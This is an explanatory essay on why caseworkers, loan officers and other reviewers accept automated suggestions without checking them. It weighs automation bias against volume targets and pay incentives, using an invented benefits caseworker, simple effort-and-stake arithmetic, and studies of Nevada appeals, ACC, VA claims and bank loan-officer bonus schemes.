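# Quotas, shortcuts and why workers accept automated suggestions without checking them

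## Automated suggestions, checking and volume targets

An automated suggestion is an answer, score, draft or recommended decision that software produces and a person can accept or change. People who decide insurance claims, read medical scans, approve loans or rule on welfare benefits now often start from one. The person makes the final decision, and organisations tend to cite this as assurance that the software's mistakes will not reach the public. That assurance depends on how carefully the person checks the suggestion before accepting it, and often they check very little. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists disagree about how much of this is due to trust in machines and how much is due to employers who count finished cases.

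Joan, an invented caseworker, decides disability claims in a public benefits office. Each claim appears on her screen with the claimant's file and a recommendation to award or refuse, which is usually right. She can accept the recommendation with one click, or she can open the file and compare the doctor's letter and work history with the rules, which takes about twenty minutes. Checking means making an effort to find out whether a suggestion is right before acting on it. If Joan then decides differently from the recommendation, her decision is an override. Her office expects twenty decisions a day and includes her count in her annual rating. Fully checking every file would take most of her working day and leave little time for a difficult claim.

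Checking a recommendation is easily confused with overriding it. Joan may read a whole file and agree with the recommendation, or she may override it on a hunch without opening the file. A manager who sees that she accepts 98 recommendations in 100 therefore cannot tell whether she reads every file and finds the software good, or reads none of them.

Real offices have begun to work in much this way. In early 2026 Nevada's employment agency was preparing to use a Google tool on appeals over unemployment benefits, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. A state employee called a referee still hears the appeal. The software then goes through the documents and the relevant law, and in about five minutes produces a ruling that the referee must sign. The old process took from ten minutes to several hours, and an agency spokesperson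 said that human review could add 10 to 30 minutes to the new one. Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* had earlier reported the objection that the agency would save time only if the review was "very cursory". By the agency's figures, that objection is about right for an appeal that used to take ten minutes, but too strong for one that took three hours, where even a 30-minute review would save time.

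New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), which pays weekly compensation to injured people, has trained a model to search medical notes, correspondence and transcripts of conversations with case managers for claims that may no longer qualify. In late November, *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants for staff to consider* (Bradley, 2026) reported that staff had reviewed 2,117 claims flagged by the model since June. A week later, *ACC defends AI assessment tool amid surge in claim suspensions* (Walton, 2026) reported that ACC had answered its critics by saying that humans still make all of its decisions. That may well be true, but it doesn't show a claimant how much of the file the person read before deciding.

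### Justified reliance and overreliance

Accepting a suggestion without checking it is sensible when the suggestion is usually right and an error would do little harm. Suppose Joan's office also refunds bus fares to medical appointments, and the software gets these refunds right 999 times in 1,000. Spending twenty minutes checking each one would waste public money. But a recommendation to stop somebody's only income may deserve a careful reading even if such recommendations are seldom wrong, because a person could lose their home over a wrong one.

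A wrong refusal, though, may cost the claimant months of rent without affecting Joan, so a habit that is reasonable for her is bad for the people whose claims she decides.

Researchers usually define overreliance by the result. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, uses the term for accepting incorrect advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice. A person who relies appropriately can tell good advice from bad and acts accordingly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also includes handing a decision to a system when doing so is inappropriate, such as when a doctor wrongly accepts an AI diagnosis without asking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) say people overrely when they follow advice although their own independent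 judgement would have led to a better outcome. Taken together, these definitions describe overreliance as accepting a suggestion that is wrong, or that the person's own judgement would have improved on.

The definition applies case by case and with hindsight. If Joan never reads the bus-fare refunds, she will eventually accept a wrong one. She will have overrelied on that refund, even though her habit was sound. A count of accepted errors therefore cannot show by itself that a worker should have behaved differently. That also depends on how often the software is wrong, how much time and effort a check takes, and how the errors affect people. Joan cannot simply decide to accept the good recommendations and reject the bad ones, because unless something on the screen reveals the error, she has to open the file to tell them apart.

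Too little reliance also does damage. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the modern discussion to Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 described the misuse of automation (relying on it too much) and its disuse (relying on it too little) as opposite failures. If Joan's managers frightened her into overriding more often, she would replace some correct decisions with incorrect ones.

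### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated suggestions instead of looking for and weighing other information. It is one possible cause of overreliance, so writers who use the two terms interchangeably assume that automation bias is why people accept bad suggestions.

The idea comes from aviation research in the 1990s. Cockpit computers by then did much of the work of calculating fuel-efficient routes and detecting faults, largely because the industry blamed many accidents on human error. The psychologist Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA, suspected that these aids were creating a new sort of error. Skitka distinguishes two types in *Automation*, her final report to the agency. People make a commission error when they follow an automated directive without verifying it or despite contradictory information. They make an omission error when they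 miss a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it.

Joan makes a commission error if she accepts the software's recommendation to refuse a claim "for lack of medical evidence" when the doctor's letter is in the file. She makes an omission error if the claimant lists an additional illness on page four, the software doesn't flag it, and she never considers it. Omission errors are easier to overlook because they leave no bad recommendation to point to afterwards.

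Skitka put 80 undergraduates through simulated flights to see whether an automated aid made people less watchful. The students had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them what to do, and Skitka warned this group that the aid could fail but the gauges never did. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and the students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, against 0.18 for the students without it. It also gave six directives that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed about four of them.

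The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it, so an airline that removed such an aid to eliminate automation bias would have made performance worse. The students with the aid also underestimated its accuracy, putting it at about 82 percent when it was 94 percent. They followed its bad directives anyway, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people defer to computers because they believe computers are infallible.

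The students did lack spare attention. The joystick task ran without a break, so every look at a gauge took attention away from it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental work, concluded that people grow complacent about automation when manual tasks compete with it for their attention, that this happens to both experts and beginners, and that simple practice does not overcome it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of automation bias in newer settings too, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. Employers have a good deal of control over all three.

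### Why organisations set volume targets

A volume target, or quota, is a required number of cases, sales, loans or queries per period, and a worker's pay, job security or rating depends on meeting it. Claimants may have reason to value quotas, because a correct award that arrives six months late has left someone without money for that time. Managers who count decisions can see where a queue is building and which teams need more staff, and caseworkers with a target know what their employer expects of them.

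Paying by volume can also raise output a great deal. When Safelite, an American firm that replaces car windscreens, switched its installers from hourly wages to payment per job, output per worker rose by 44 percent, in part because the new scheme attracted faster workers. According to Living Economics, a computer system traced each job to its installer, who had to fix any faulty work at his own expense. Most offices lack these safeguards against careless work.

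A benefits office can rarely do the second of these. On the day Joan refuses a claim, a wrong refusal looks exactly like a right one. The mistake comes to light months later if the claimant appeals, and perhaps never if the claimant gives up. Counting Joan's decisions takes almost no work, but to learn how good they are, somebody qualified has to reread the files, which is roughly as much work as deciding them again.

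In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled jobs that mix duties that are easy to measure with duties that are hard to measure. In their model, a worker divides limited attention among several tasks, and an employer who pays more for one task draws attention away from the rest. Piece rates may then lead workers to increase output at the expense of quality. The harder quality is to measure, the weaker the reward for quantity should be, and in some circumstances the best contract is a fixed wage that ignores measured output. These results depend on the duties competing for the same attention, as Joan's do, because she can't close other files during the twenty minutes she spends on one.

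The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) disability system shows the imbalance. In fiscal year 2024, staff at the Philadelphia regional office had to complete about 62,000 claims for their director to earn a "fully successful" rating, and about 66,900 for an "outstanding" one. Quality reviewers, meanwhile, generally read three randomly selected cases a month for each claims processor. These figures come from the VA Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025).

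The same department can point to a smaller backlog as a result of its emphasis on production. Claims pending for at least 125 days fell from more than 400,000 in March 2024 to around 70,000, according to NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes*. Targets don't explain the whole drop, since the department had earlier added 7,300 claims processors. Staff and lawyers also say that accuracy has suffered, which the department denies.

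Targets don't reliably increase volume either. In *Incentives in the Public Sector*, Burgess, Propper and Ratto (2017) studied team bonuses for quantity and quality in Britain's public employment service. They found that the bonuses had no significant effect on average but produced a substantial gain in small teams, and that they affected the well-measured quantities more than quality.

### Trust in the machine or pressure to finish

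Suppose Joan accepts the software's suggestion to refuse a claim without opening the file, and the suggestion is wrong. She may have believed the software, or she may have doubted it but had eleven more claims to close before five o'clock. Her employer should care which it was, because the remedies differ. Training and better on-screen explanations might correct a mistaken belief, but they would do little for someone who already knows that the software makes mistakes and doesn't have time to look for them.

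The research literature tends to explain overreliance by what people believe about the AI. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* reports that definitions from several disciplines agree that overreliance is typically unintentional and stems from misaligned trust or expectations, although it also mentions organisations that treat AI systems as authoritative. Holstein and colleagues dispute this emphasis, arguing that even a perfectly rational person with complete information about the software's accuracy will sometimes accept advice she could have improved on, because the improvement is not worth her effort.

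Quotas and excessive trust in computers can each lead people to skip checks without the other. Skitka's students had no quota and took part for course credit, yet they followed a computer's bad directives. In Philadelphia there was a quota but no machine making recommendations. A senior employee there, whose job was to give final approval to decisions that colleagues had prepared, authorised about 85,300 claims in three years. The VA Office of Inspector General found that this person spent an average of 4.7 minutes on each, against a national average of about 21, and in one six-month period approved some 300 decisions without opening a single document. Trust in colleagues may have contributed, but excessive trust in computers cannot explain those approvals. The case involves one extraordinary employee, whom investigators examined after a complaint, so it is weak evidence of how common such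 behaviour is.

Joan's office has both the software and the quota, so it is very hard to tell by observation which one leads staff to accept suggestions without checking them. A lawyer who represents veterans told NOTUS that some overburdened claims staff are "incentivized to say, 'AI said it's good, I'll just click approve.'" That is an outsider's guess at their motives, and it blames both the software and the workload. An experimenter can isolate the effect of pay by changing it and keeping the software the same. Holstein and colleagues had 180 people classify the same set of blurred images with the same AI advice under three different payment schemes, and found that the scheme affected how much they overrelied on the advice.

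## Why accepting without checking can be the cheapest choice

If changing people's pay changes how often they accept bad advice, some of them must be weighing the effort of thinking against what it earns them. Economists and psychologists have assumed for decades that people would rather avoid mental effort, much like physical effort. Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010) could find no experiment that had tested this assumption directly, so they ran several, which they report in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*.

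### Evidence that people avoid mental effort

In the first experiment, 43 young adults chose 500 times between two decks of cards on a screen. Every card showed a coloured number. If the number was blue, the participant had to say whether it was below five, and if it was purple, whether it was even. In one deck the colour nearly always matched the previous card's, so people could keep applying the same rule. In the other deck the colour changed nine times in ten, so they had to keep switching rules. Nobody told them about this difference, and neither deck paid more. They chose the easier deck 68 percent of the time.

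The participants probably didn't choose the easy deck to finish early, because the experimenters had told them that the session would last an hour however fast they went. Avoiding mistakes probably wasn't the reason either, since the 14 participants who made errors at a higher rate on the easy deck chose it even more often than the rest, 80 percent of the time. Twelve participants said they had never noticed a difference between the decks, even after hearing what it was, and they chose the easy one 71 percent of the time. In a later experiment with mental arithmetic, people preferred subtractions that didn't require carrying a digit 73 percent of the time.

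A little money offset this preference. Kool and colleagues had people play a game they could win by either filling a board with pieces or clearing it. Partway through many games the number of pieces suddenly changed, which often made it quicker to switch approaches. Switching took thought because it reversed what each key did. Unpaid players took the slower approach 43 percent of the time after such a change, compared with 34 percent at the start of a game, when they had no approach to abandon. In a new group paid for each completed game, the figures were 32 and 30 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. One cent a game worked about as well as ten, which is odd if people weigh effort against money, though one cent may already have removed nearly all of the preference.

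Most of these participants were students doing tasks that took a second or two, and they chose the easier option 68 percent of the time, which is far from refusing hard work. But Joan's easy option is much easier than theirs. They had to classify a number whichever deck they chose, whereas she can close a disability claim with almost no thought.

### The acceptance rule

Holstein and colleagues derive a rule for when a worker will accept an automated suggestion from the effort it takes to solve a case. Suppose Joan gains points when her final answer is right and loses points when it is wrong. Her stake, s, is the gain plus the loss, which is how much better off she is being right than wrong. Solving the case herself takes effort, λ, whether or not she gets it right, and this is also measured in points so that it can be compared with the stake. The software is right with probability P_AI,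 and Joan, working alone, is right with probability P_H.

If Joan accepts the suggestion, she can expect P_AI × s, minus the penalty for being wrong. If she solves the case, she can expect P_H × s, minus the same penalty and minus λ. The penalty appears on both sides and cancels out. She therefore accepts when P_AI × s is at least P_H × s − λ. Dividing by s gives the rule:

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/s

In an invented example, Joan is right 90 percent of the time, the software is right 80 percent of the time, and her stake is 10 points. If solving the case takes 1.5 points of effort, the threshold for accepting the software's answer is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. The software's accuracy is above that, so Joan accepts an answer that she knows is less likely to be right than her own. If solving takes only 0.5 points, the threshold rises to 0.85, which is above the software's accuracy, so she does the work. Her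 own judgement adds ten percentage points to the chance of a right answer, which is worth one point at a stake of 10, so she will put in up to one point of effort.

In this example, Joan knows exactly how good the software is and how good she is, so she doesn't trust it too much. Raising her stake would narrow the gap, because the effort would matter less by comparison, but some gap would remain as long as thinking takes any effort.

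The claimant has a much larger stake in the answer than Joan does. If a correct answer were worth 200 points to the claimant, the extra ten percentage points of accuracy would be worth 20, far more than the 1.5 points of effort Joan would save by not checking. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) assumes a similar mismatch between workers and institutions. An institution usually gains more from a correct decision than the worker does, loses more from a wrong one, and bears only part of the worker's effort. A choice that is rational for the worker can therefore leave the institution worse off than before it bought the software.

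### When a check pays for itself

The acceptance rule compares accepting a suggestion with solving the case from scratch. But Joan can also check, which means reading the file with the recommendation in front of her and looking for a reason to doubt it. That is usually less work than starting again. It improves the outcome only if the suggestion is wrong and she notices. Writing p for the share of suggestions that are wrong, and letting λ now stand for the effort of the check, she should check only if:

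p × (chance of catching the error) × s > λ

Suppose 5 percent of suggestions are wrong, a check catches 80 percent of errors, and Joan's stake is still 10. A check is then worth 0.05 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.4 points, so she will skip it if she values the effort it takes at half a point. Over 100 checks, she would expect to meet five wrong suggestions and catch four of them. The other 96 checks would not change her decision. Checking will therefore usually feel like wasted work, and more so as the software improves and p falls.

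This version slightly overstates the value of checking, because it treats an error as fixed once Joan has found it. In Huang and colleagues' model, a worker who catches an error must then do the case by hand, which takes effort and may also go wrong. If we subtract 1.5 points for the effort of redoing a case and Joan is right 90 percent of the time, catching an error is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1.5 = 7.5 points to her instead of 10. The value of the check drops from 0.4 to 0.3. A caseworker who is already behind has good reason not to look for errors she would then have to fix.

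Huang and colleagues also find that behaviour in their model can change abruptly. A worker who becomes slightly slower at doing cases by hand may go from handling every case personally to accepting every suggestion unread. This happens because each case handed to the software brings the same gain or loss, so if handing over one is worthwhile, handing over all of them is too. When they make each further handover less worthwhile than the last, the change becomes gradual, and workers hand over only some cases. Real caseworkers are probably closer to this gradual version, since they know that some files are harder than others. Even so, a manager may get little warning before a worker stops reading files.

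### What a daily target does to the arithmetic

So far Joan has been free to check whenever a check is worth the time it takes. Under a quota, she may lose that choice. Suppose she moves to a team that handles shorter claims and works a 480-minute day. Deciding a case takes 6 minutes with the software's suggestion, and a full check adds 9. As before, 5 percent of suggestions are wrong and a check catches 80 percent of the errors. These numbers are illustrative. In the table, Joan meets her target first and spends any remaining time on checks.

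| Cases required per day | Minutes left for checks | Full checks possible | Wrong suggestions expected | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 288 | 32 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 40 | 240 | 26 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 60 | 120 | 13 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Joan can check every case when her target is 32, and she misses about one error every three days, but at a target of 80 she can't check any and issues about four wrong decisions a day. Her skill, honesty and opinion of the software are the same in every row. If her manager set a target of 60 and also told her to check every case fully, she would need a fifteen-hour day.

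The higher target also leads to more correct decisions. With 80 cases a day, Joan gets about 76 right, compared with fewer than 32 under the lowest target. Her office should probably choose the higher target for bus-fare refunds, but perhaps not for decisions to stop somebody's income.

Joan could use her spare time better than she does in the table. If she could pick out files that were twice as likely as average to contain an error, her 13 checks under the target of 60 would catch about one error a day instead of half of one. She could also spread the 120 minutes evenly and look at every file for two minutes. Her 13 full checks catch about 17 percent of the day's errors, and the quick looks may well catch more, because the most obvious mistakes tend to turn up first. Huang and colleagues also assume in their model that each further bit of checking finds less than the one before. Neither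 tactic helps under the target of 80, which leaves her no spare time.

A target also gives workers more to lose by checking, even when they have time to check. In nine minutes Joan could close one and a half more cases. If her rating depends on her count, the λ in the checking rule must include both the tedium of reading and the rating points she gives up.

### Paying for what managers can count

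Pay can discourage checking even when workers have plenty of time for it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, how tiring the work is depends only on the total attention a worker gives to her job, so an hour of checking tires Joan exactly as much as an hour of closing files. They also assume that people will do some work without any bonus. Suppose Joan is willing to work seven hours for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how she divides them. If her manager asks her to spend three of those hours checking, she has no reason to refuse.

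Now the office starts paying her a pound for each decision. Each hour she moves from checking to closing files earns her money and takes no extra effort, so she has no reason to stop until she has given up checking altogether. In this model even a penny per decision would have the same effect, because she loses nothing by checking less.

Holmstrom and Milgrom work this out for a builder who remodels a house. The owner can see whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. They prove that the best contract is a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder doesn't mind financial risk. The proof relies on the strong assumption that the job is worth nothing to the owner if the builder neglects the unmeasured part. Benefits decisions don't fit that assumption, since 95 percent of Joan's would be right without any checking. The proof therefore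 doesn't imply that her office should abandon pay for volume altogether, only that it should count the lost checking as one of the drawbacks.

The same model has an exception. If doing more of one task makes another easier, a reward for the first also encourages the second. Before her office bought the software, Joan had to read a file to decide it, so a target for decisions was partly a target for reading. The software breaks that link by giving her a decision she can submit without reading the file. A quota that did little harm for years might therefore do much more once the software arrives, even if nobody changes the number.

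The management scholar Steven Kerr had made the general point without any mathematics in a 1975 essay, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. One of his examples is a health insurer that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately. Managers tracked accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint, but customers seldom complain about being overpaid. Writing to a doctor to clear up a doubt would also have hurt the staff's record for paying claims within two days. New employees soon learned an informal rule: "When in doubt, pay it out!" Kerr chose his cases because they make the point, so they don't show how often reward schemes go wrong in this way.

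Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that large organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a seemingly inconsistent reward scheme can be a sensible way to do so. Joan's office needs to be both fast and accurate, so a manager may have good reason to reward speed and leave accuracy to training and professional pride. This works only if staff have their own reasons to care about accuracy, which would add to the stake in the rules above.

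An office that could tell right decisions from wrong ones might pay for right ones instead. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, argue that AI can make even this more expensive. In their model, careful work always produces a good result, while adequate work produces one only some of the time. Citing studies of writing and customer support, they assume that AI makes adequate work much easier and careful work only a little easier.

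Suppose careful work takes Joan 10 points of effort and is always right, while adequate work takes 6 points and is right 80 percent of the time. If she gets a bonus for correct work, being careful takes 4 extra points of effort and raises her chance of the bonus by 20 percentage points, so the bonus must be worth at least 4 ÷ 0.2 = 20 points to make care worthwhile. Software then reduces the effort to 8 points for careful work and 1 point for adequate work. The difference grows to 7 points, so the bonus must rise to 35. Her employer may decide that adequate work is good enough and redesign the job around it.

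This result depends on which kind of work the software makes easier. A system that opened the doctor's letter at the relevant paragraph would make checking easier, so a smaller bonus could be enough to encourage it.

### What the rules assume about workers

Both rules assume that Joan knows how often the software is wrong, but she probably doesn't. Skitka's students underestimated their aid's accuracy by about 12 percentage points even after watching it work for a whole session. Suppose Joan loses 0.3 points by making a check. If the true error rate is 5 percent, the check is worth 0.4 points under the simple checking rule, so she ought to make it. But if she believes the error rate is 2 percent, she will value the check at 0.16 points and skip it. In Huang and colleagues' model, workers who overestimated the AI handed over too much, while those who underestimated it did more by hand and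 lost some of its benefits.

Joan will also find it hard to correct a mistaken belief about the error rate, since checking is her main way of discovering it. If she stops checking, she will stop seeing errors and may conclude that there aren't any.

A second doubt is whether people calculate at all. Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that cognitive biases and attitudes to risk may lead people away from their rule, and that rewards and effort may not combine by simple addition and subtraction. Kool's twelve unaware participants are harder to reconcile with the rule. They avoided effort without noticing that one deck required more of it, so they can't have been consciously weighing effort against reward. An economist could fairly reply that the rule only has to predict what people do, provided that people do check more when the stake rises or the effort falls.

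The rules also leave out habit, because they treat every case as a fresh choice. In one of Kool's experiments, participants showed no preference for the easier option in the first five-minute run but a strong one by the third. They seem to have learned which option was easier and then kept choosing it. If Joan has clicked "accept" for a year, she may keep doing so after her office halves the quota, even though she now has time to check and something to gain from it. These laboratory sessions were too short to show how long such a habit would last.

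### Attention as a rival explanation

Some psychologists would object that workers rarely make the decision this arithmetic describes. On their account, Joan's attention goes to other demands, without her ever deciding that a check isn't worthwhile. She may even open the file, look at the doctor's letter and fail to notice that it contradicts the recommendation.

The main source for this view is Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of complacency and bias. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises the review as explaining both problems by how people allocate attention. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) takes the same lesson from it, that people give less attention to whatever a machine is handling. This view also fits the claim in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* that overreliance is typically unintentional.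 If this is right, a bonus for accuracy should achieve little, because Joan already thinks she is being careful.

One clinician's records hint that a person can check an AI's suggestions and still miss most of its errors. Huang and colleagues used 38 diagnostic cases to show how real data could supply the numbers for their model, and counted a case as correct only if all 14 findings matched the experts' labels. The clinician got 17 cases right alone, the AI got 14 right alone, and the clinician with the AI got 15 right in about a third less time. By fitting their model to these figures, Huang and colleagues estimated that the clinician spent about nine-tenths of the remaining time on checking but caught only about 9 percent of the AI's errors. These estimates look more like checking and missing errors than like a choice to give up a little accuracy for speed, which the scores and times alone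 would suggest. This is weak evidence, because a difference of two cases could be luck and the estimates depend on the model being right.

Experiments with money count against the strongest version of the attention account, which implies that incentives barely affect acceptance. In one study in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), a larger bonus for doing the task properly reduced overreliance. Holstein and colleagues also changed people's reliance by changing their pay.

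The results in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) are more mixed. When money was at stake, people asked for AI advice less often, and those who had advice available gave more correct answers. In a further experiment that paid people question by question, money also made them more willing to admit that they didn't know. But having AI advice available made them less willing to admit it, and paying for accuracy did not remove that effect. So a ready answer seems to keep some of its appeal even when people are paid to be right. The finding in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts automation bias doesn't show why people accept suggestions unchecked, since they might take a shortcut to save effort or because they have stopped paying attention.

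Cutting Joan's caseload wouldn't show which account is right, because she would catch more errors under both. She would give up less to make each check, and she would have more attention to spare. A better test would keep her workload and software the same and raise only her stake, for example with a larger reward for correct decisions. The experimenter would add seeded errors (cases with deliberately wrong suggestions) to her queue and record which files she opened.

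If effort is the obstacle, Joan should open more files when the stake is higher and catch more of the seeded errors. If attention is the obstacle, she should open about as many files as before and overlook the same share of the errors in them. She might also open more files but still overlook the same share in each, in which case the money would have made her check more often but not more accurately. Some offices could already run part of this test. The investigators in Philadelphia could tell which decisions an employee had approved without opening a document, so the computer system there evidently records who opens what.

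## Sales targets and pay by volume

Banks have come closer than benefits offices to running this test, partly because missed payments eventually reveal a bad loan. A loan officer's work is also much like Joan's. Software gives each applicant a credit score, and the officer can rely on it or look further. Looking further takes time and may turn up a reason to refuse the loan.

### A bank that paid its officers for making loans

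Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, studied one of the largest commercial banks in the United States. For years it had paid its small-business loan officers a fixed salary. In January 2005 its New England division moved about half of them to a new scheme, hoping they would find new customers. These officers kept 80 percent of their salary and could earn a bonus. Half of the bonus score depended on how many dollars they lent, a quarter on how many loans they made and a quarter on how quickly they reached decisions. Officers could not take part if reviewers found fault with more than 5 percent of their approvals.

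An earlier merger had left the bank with two personnel computer systems, and it introduced the bonus only for officers on one of them. The choice of officers wasn't random, but it was unrelated to how good they were. In 2004 the two groups had received similar applications and made similar loans.

Approvals then rose in both groups. The officers who stayed on salary approved 45 percent of applications in 2004 and 51 percent in 2005, while those who moved to the bonus went from 44 to 59 percent. Because approvals rose even among salaried officers, Agarwal and Ben-David attributed only the extra rise in the other group to the bonus. Using the same kind of comparison, they estimated that the bonus led officers to make 31 percent more loans and to make them 15 percent larger.

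The officers managed this by approving more of the applications they received, rather than by finding new customers. According to the paper's abstract, they attracted new applications, but the paper's tests detected no increase in the number or quality of applications. The officers lent more than the applicant had asked for in 17 percent of their loans, compared with about 3 percent for officers on salary.

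Of the loans that the bonus group made in 2005, 5.2 percent were at least 90 days overdue within a year, up from 4.2 percent of the loans the same officers had made in 2004. Agarwal and Ben-David report this as a 24 percent rise in the abstract of the version published in 2018. Their drafts also give a figure of 28 percent, which comes from a regression that put the increase at 1.2 percentage points on a base of 4.3. By either measure, the bank got about one extra bad loan per hundred. Its risk managers noticed the defaults, and in early 2006 the bank put everybody back on salary.

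### Credit scores in place of judgement

Economists who study lending distinguish between hard and soft information. Hard information is anything an officer can record and somebody else can verify, such as a credit score or the value of a house offered as security. Soft information is what the officer learns from dealing with the applicant. A baker's vague answers about why she needs the money may be a good reason to refuse her, but the officer would find that difficult to prove to a manager. Officers at this bank put their overall opinion of each applicant into a risk rating from 1 to 10.

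Officers relied more on hard information under the bonus scheme. Agarwal and Ben-David estimate that credit scores from an outside agency counted for nearly twice as much in approval decisions as for officers on salary, while the officers' own ratings counted for about a third as much. The second estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

On paper, the applicants approved by officers on bonuses looked no riskier than those approved by other officers. More of them defaulted, so Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that the officers ignored warning signs that were not in the recorded data. They infer this by elimination, because they could not observe what each officer noticed. Some of the extra defaults may simply have happened because businesses borrowed more than they had asked for and so had more to repay. Such loans defaulted more often even when salaried officers made them.

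The rule about faulty approvals did not prevent any of this. Reviewers could presumably catch a missing tax return, but they would have struggled to notice that the officer had left out a bad impression.

The bonus also seems to have made defaults harder for the bank to predict. To test this, Agarwal and Ben-David fitted a statistical model to the bank's 2004 loans, using data such as credit scores and the amount requested. The model's predictions were still useful for loans that salaried officers made in 2005, but for loans made under the bonus, they had no detectable relation to which borrowers defaulted.

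One possible reason is that the model was built from loans that people had already screened. Suppose two bakeries have the same credit score, and an officer interviews both owners and turns one down. Only the approved loan enters the records, which make bakeries with this score look likely to repay. If officers start approving bakeries like the one turned down, borrowers with that score will default more often than before. Something similar could happen in Joan's office if its software were built from the decisions of caseworkers who read their files. If caseworkers then stopped reading the files, the software's error rate might rise while nobody was checking for errors.

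The model's failure was probably due more to unusual loan sizes than to neglected interviews. The bank's records show that it kept working for loans no larger than the applicant had requested but failed for larger ones. Very few loans had exceeded the requested amount in 2004, so the model had little data on them.

### Why a bonus for approvals discourages investigation

Agarwal and Wang (2009), in *Perverse Incentives at the Banks?*, studied the same pilot at the same bank. Both papers report 7,788 applications to the bonus group in 2005 and 192 defaults among the loans it made, so they can't confirm each other. Agarwal and Wang do add a theory of how the officers behaved and a figure for how fast they worked.

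Agarwal and Wang's theory starts from the fact that a loan officer earned nothing for a refusal. Suppose an officer gets $50 for each loan and is fairly sure that an application is sound. She could spend fifteen minutes phoning one of the applicant's suppliers. If the supplier has no complaints, she makes the loan and earns the same $50 she would have earned anyway. If the supplier mentions months of unpaid bills, she has to refuse the loan and loses the $50. The call is worth making only if a failed loan would hurt her career by more than the bonus is worth. In the model, once the bonus is large enough that officers would approve doubtful applications anyway, raising it further leads them to investigate less.

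Joan's target is different because it counts refusals as well as awards. If she finds an error, she loses time but still gets credit for the case. The bank's officers had a reason to hurry and also a reason to say yes, and the pilot can't separate the effects of the two. Its results therefore probably overstate the effect of a plain quota for decisions.

Agarwal and Wang report that the bonus group's average time per application fell by 21 percent, from 1.35 to 1.06. The percentage is safer to use than the amounts, which Agarwal and Wang give in days but Agarwal and Ben-David give in months. Officers on salary also became slightly faster, from 1.38 to 1.32. After adjusting for this and for differences between applications, Agarwal and Ben-David attribute to the bonus a fall of about three days in forty, or roughly 8 percent.

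Even the smaller figure covers the whole period from application to decision, so it doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading. A file may lie untouched for much of that period. Officers earned points for quick decisions, so they may have shortened the waiting without spending less time reading. Agarwal and Wang found that loans defaulted less often when officers had taken longer over them, especially under the bonus. This may be because hurried officers missed things, or because cautious officers are also slower.

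Whether the scheme was a mistake for the bank depends on what it earned from the additional loans. Agarwal and Wang estimate that the bank lost about $6.9 million in 2005, assuming it earned fees of 2 percent on each loan and lost half of any loan that defaulted. If it had earned somewhat more, it would not have lost money.

### Paying officers for good loans and charging them for bad ones

An experiment with loan officers in India comes much closer to the test proposed for Joan. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015) invited about 200 officers from several commercial banks to judge real applications for small-business loans. A lender had already dealt with these applications, so the researchers knew which borrowers had repaid, but the officers did not. The officers judged six files in a session, and software recorded which sections of each file they opened.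 They could not meet the applicants, so they decided from the file alone, as Joan does.

Cole and colleagues assigned pay schemes at random. The table gives their payments in rupees for each decision. The last column, an illustration based on those payments, shows the most that an officer who cared only about money should pay to find out for certain whether an applicant with an 80 percent chance of repaying would repay.

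| Pay scheme | Approves, loan is repaid | Approves, loan defaults | Refuses | Value of knowing for certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 20 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Penalty for bad loans | 50 | −100 | 0 | 20 |
| Volume | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Under the penalty scheme, an officer who approves this application without reading it can expect to earn 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 rupees. If she knew in advance whether the loan would be repaid, she would approve only if it would be, and could expect 0.8 × 50 = 40 rupees. That knowledge is therefore worth 20 rupees to her. Under volume pay it is worth nothing, because she earns 20 rupees for approving the loan whether or not it is repaid.

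The penalty scheme got officers to read more. When reading was free, they opened an average of about five sections per file, and they opened 0.4 more under the penalty scheme than under basic pay. In sessions where they had to pay 3 rupees for each section beyond the first two, the penalty scheme added between 0.8 and 1.2 sections. Officers also became 11 percentage points less likely to approve a loan that had in fact defaulted.

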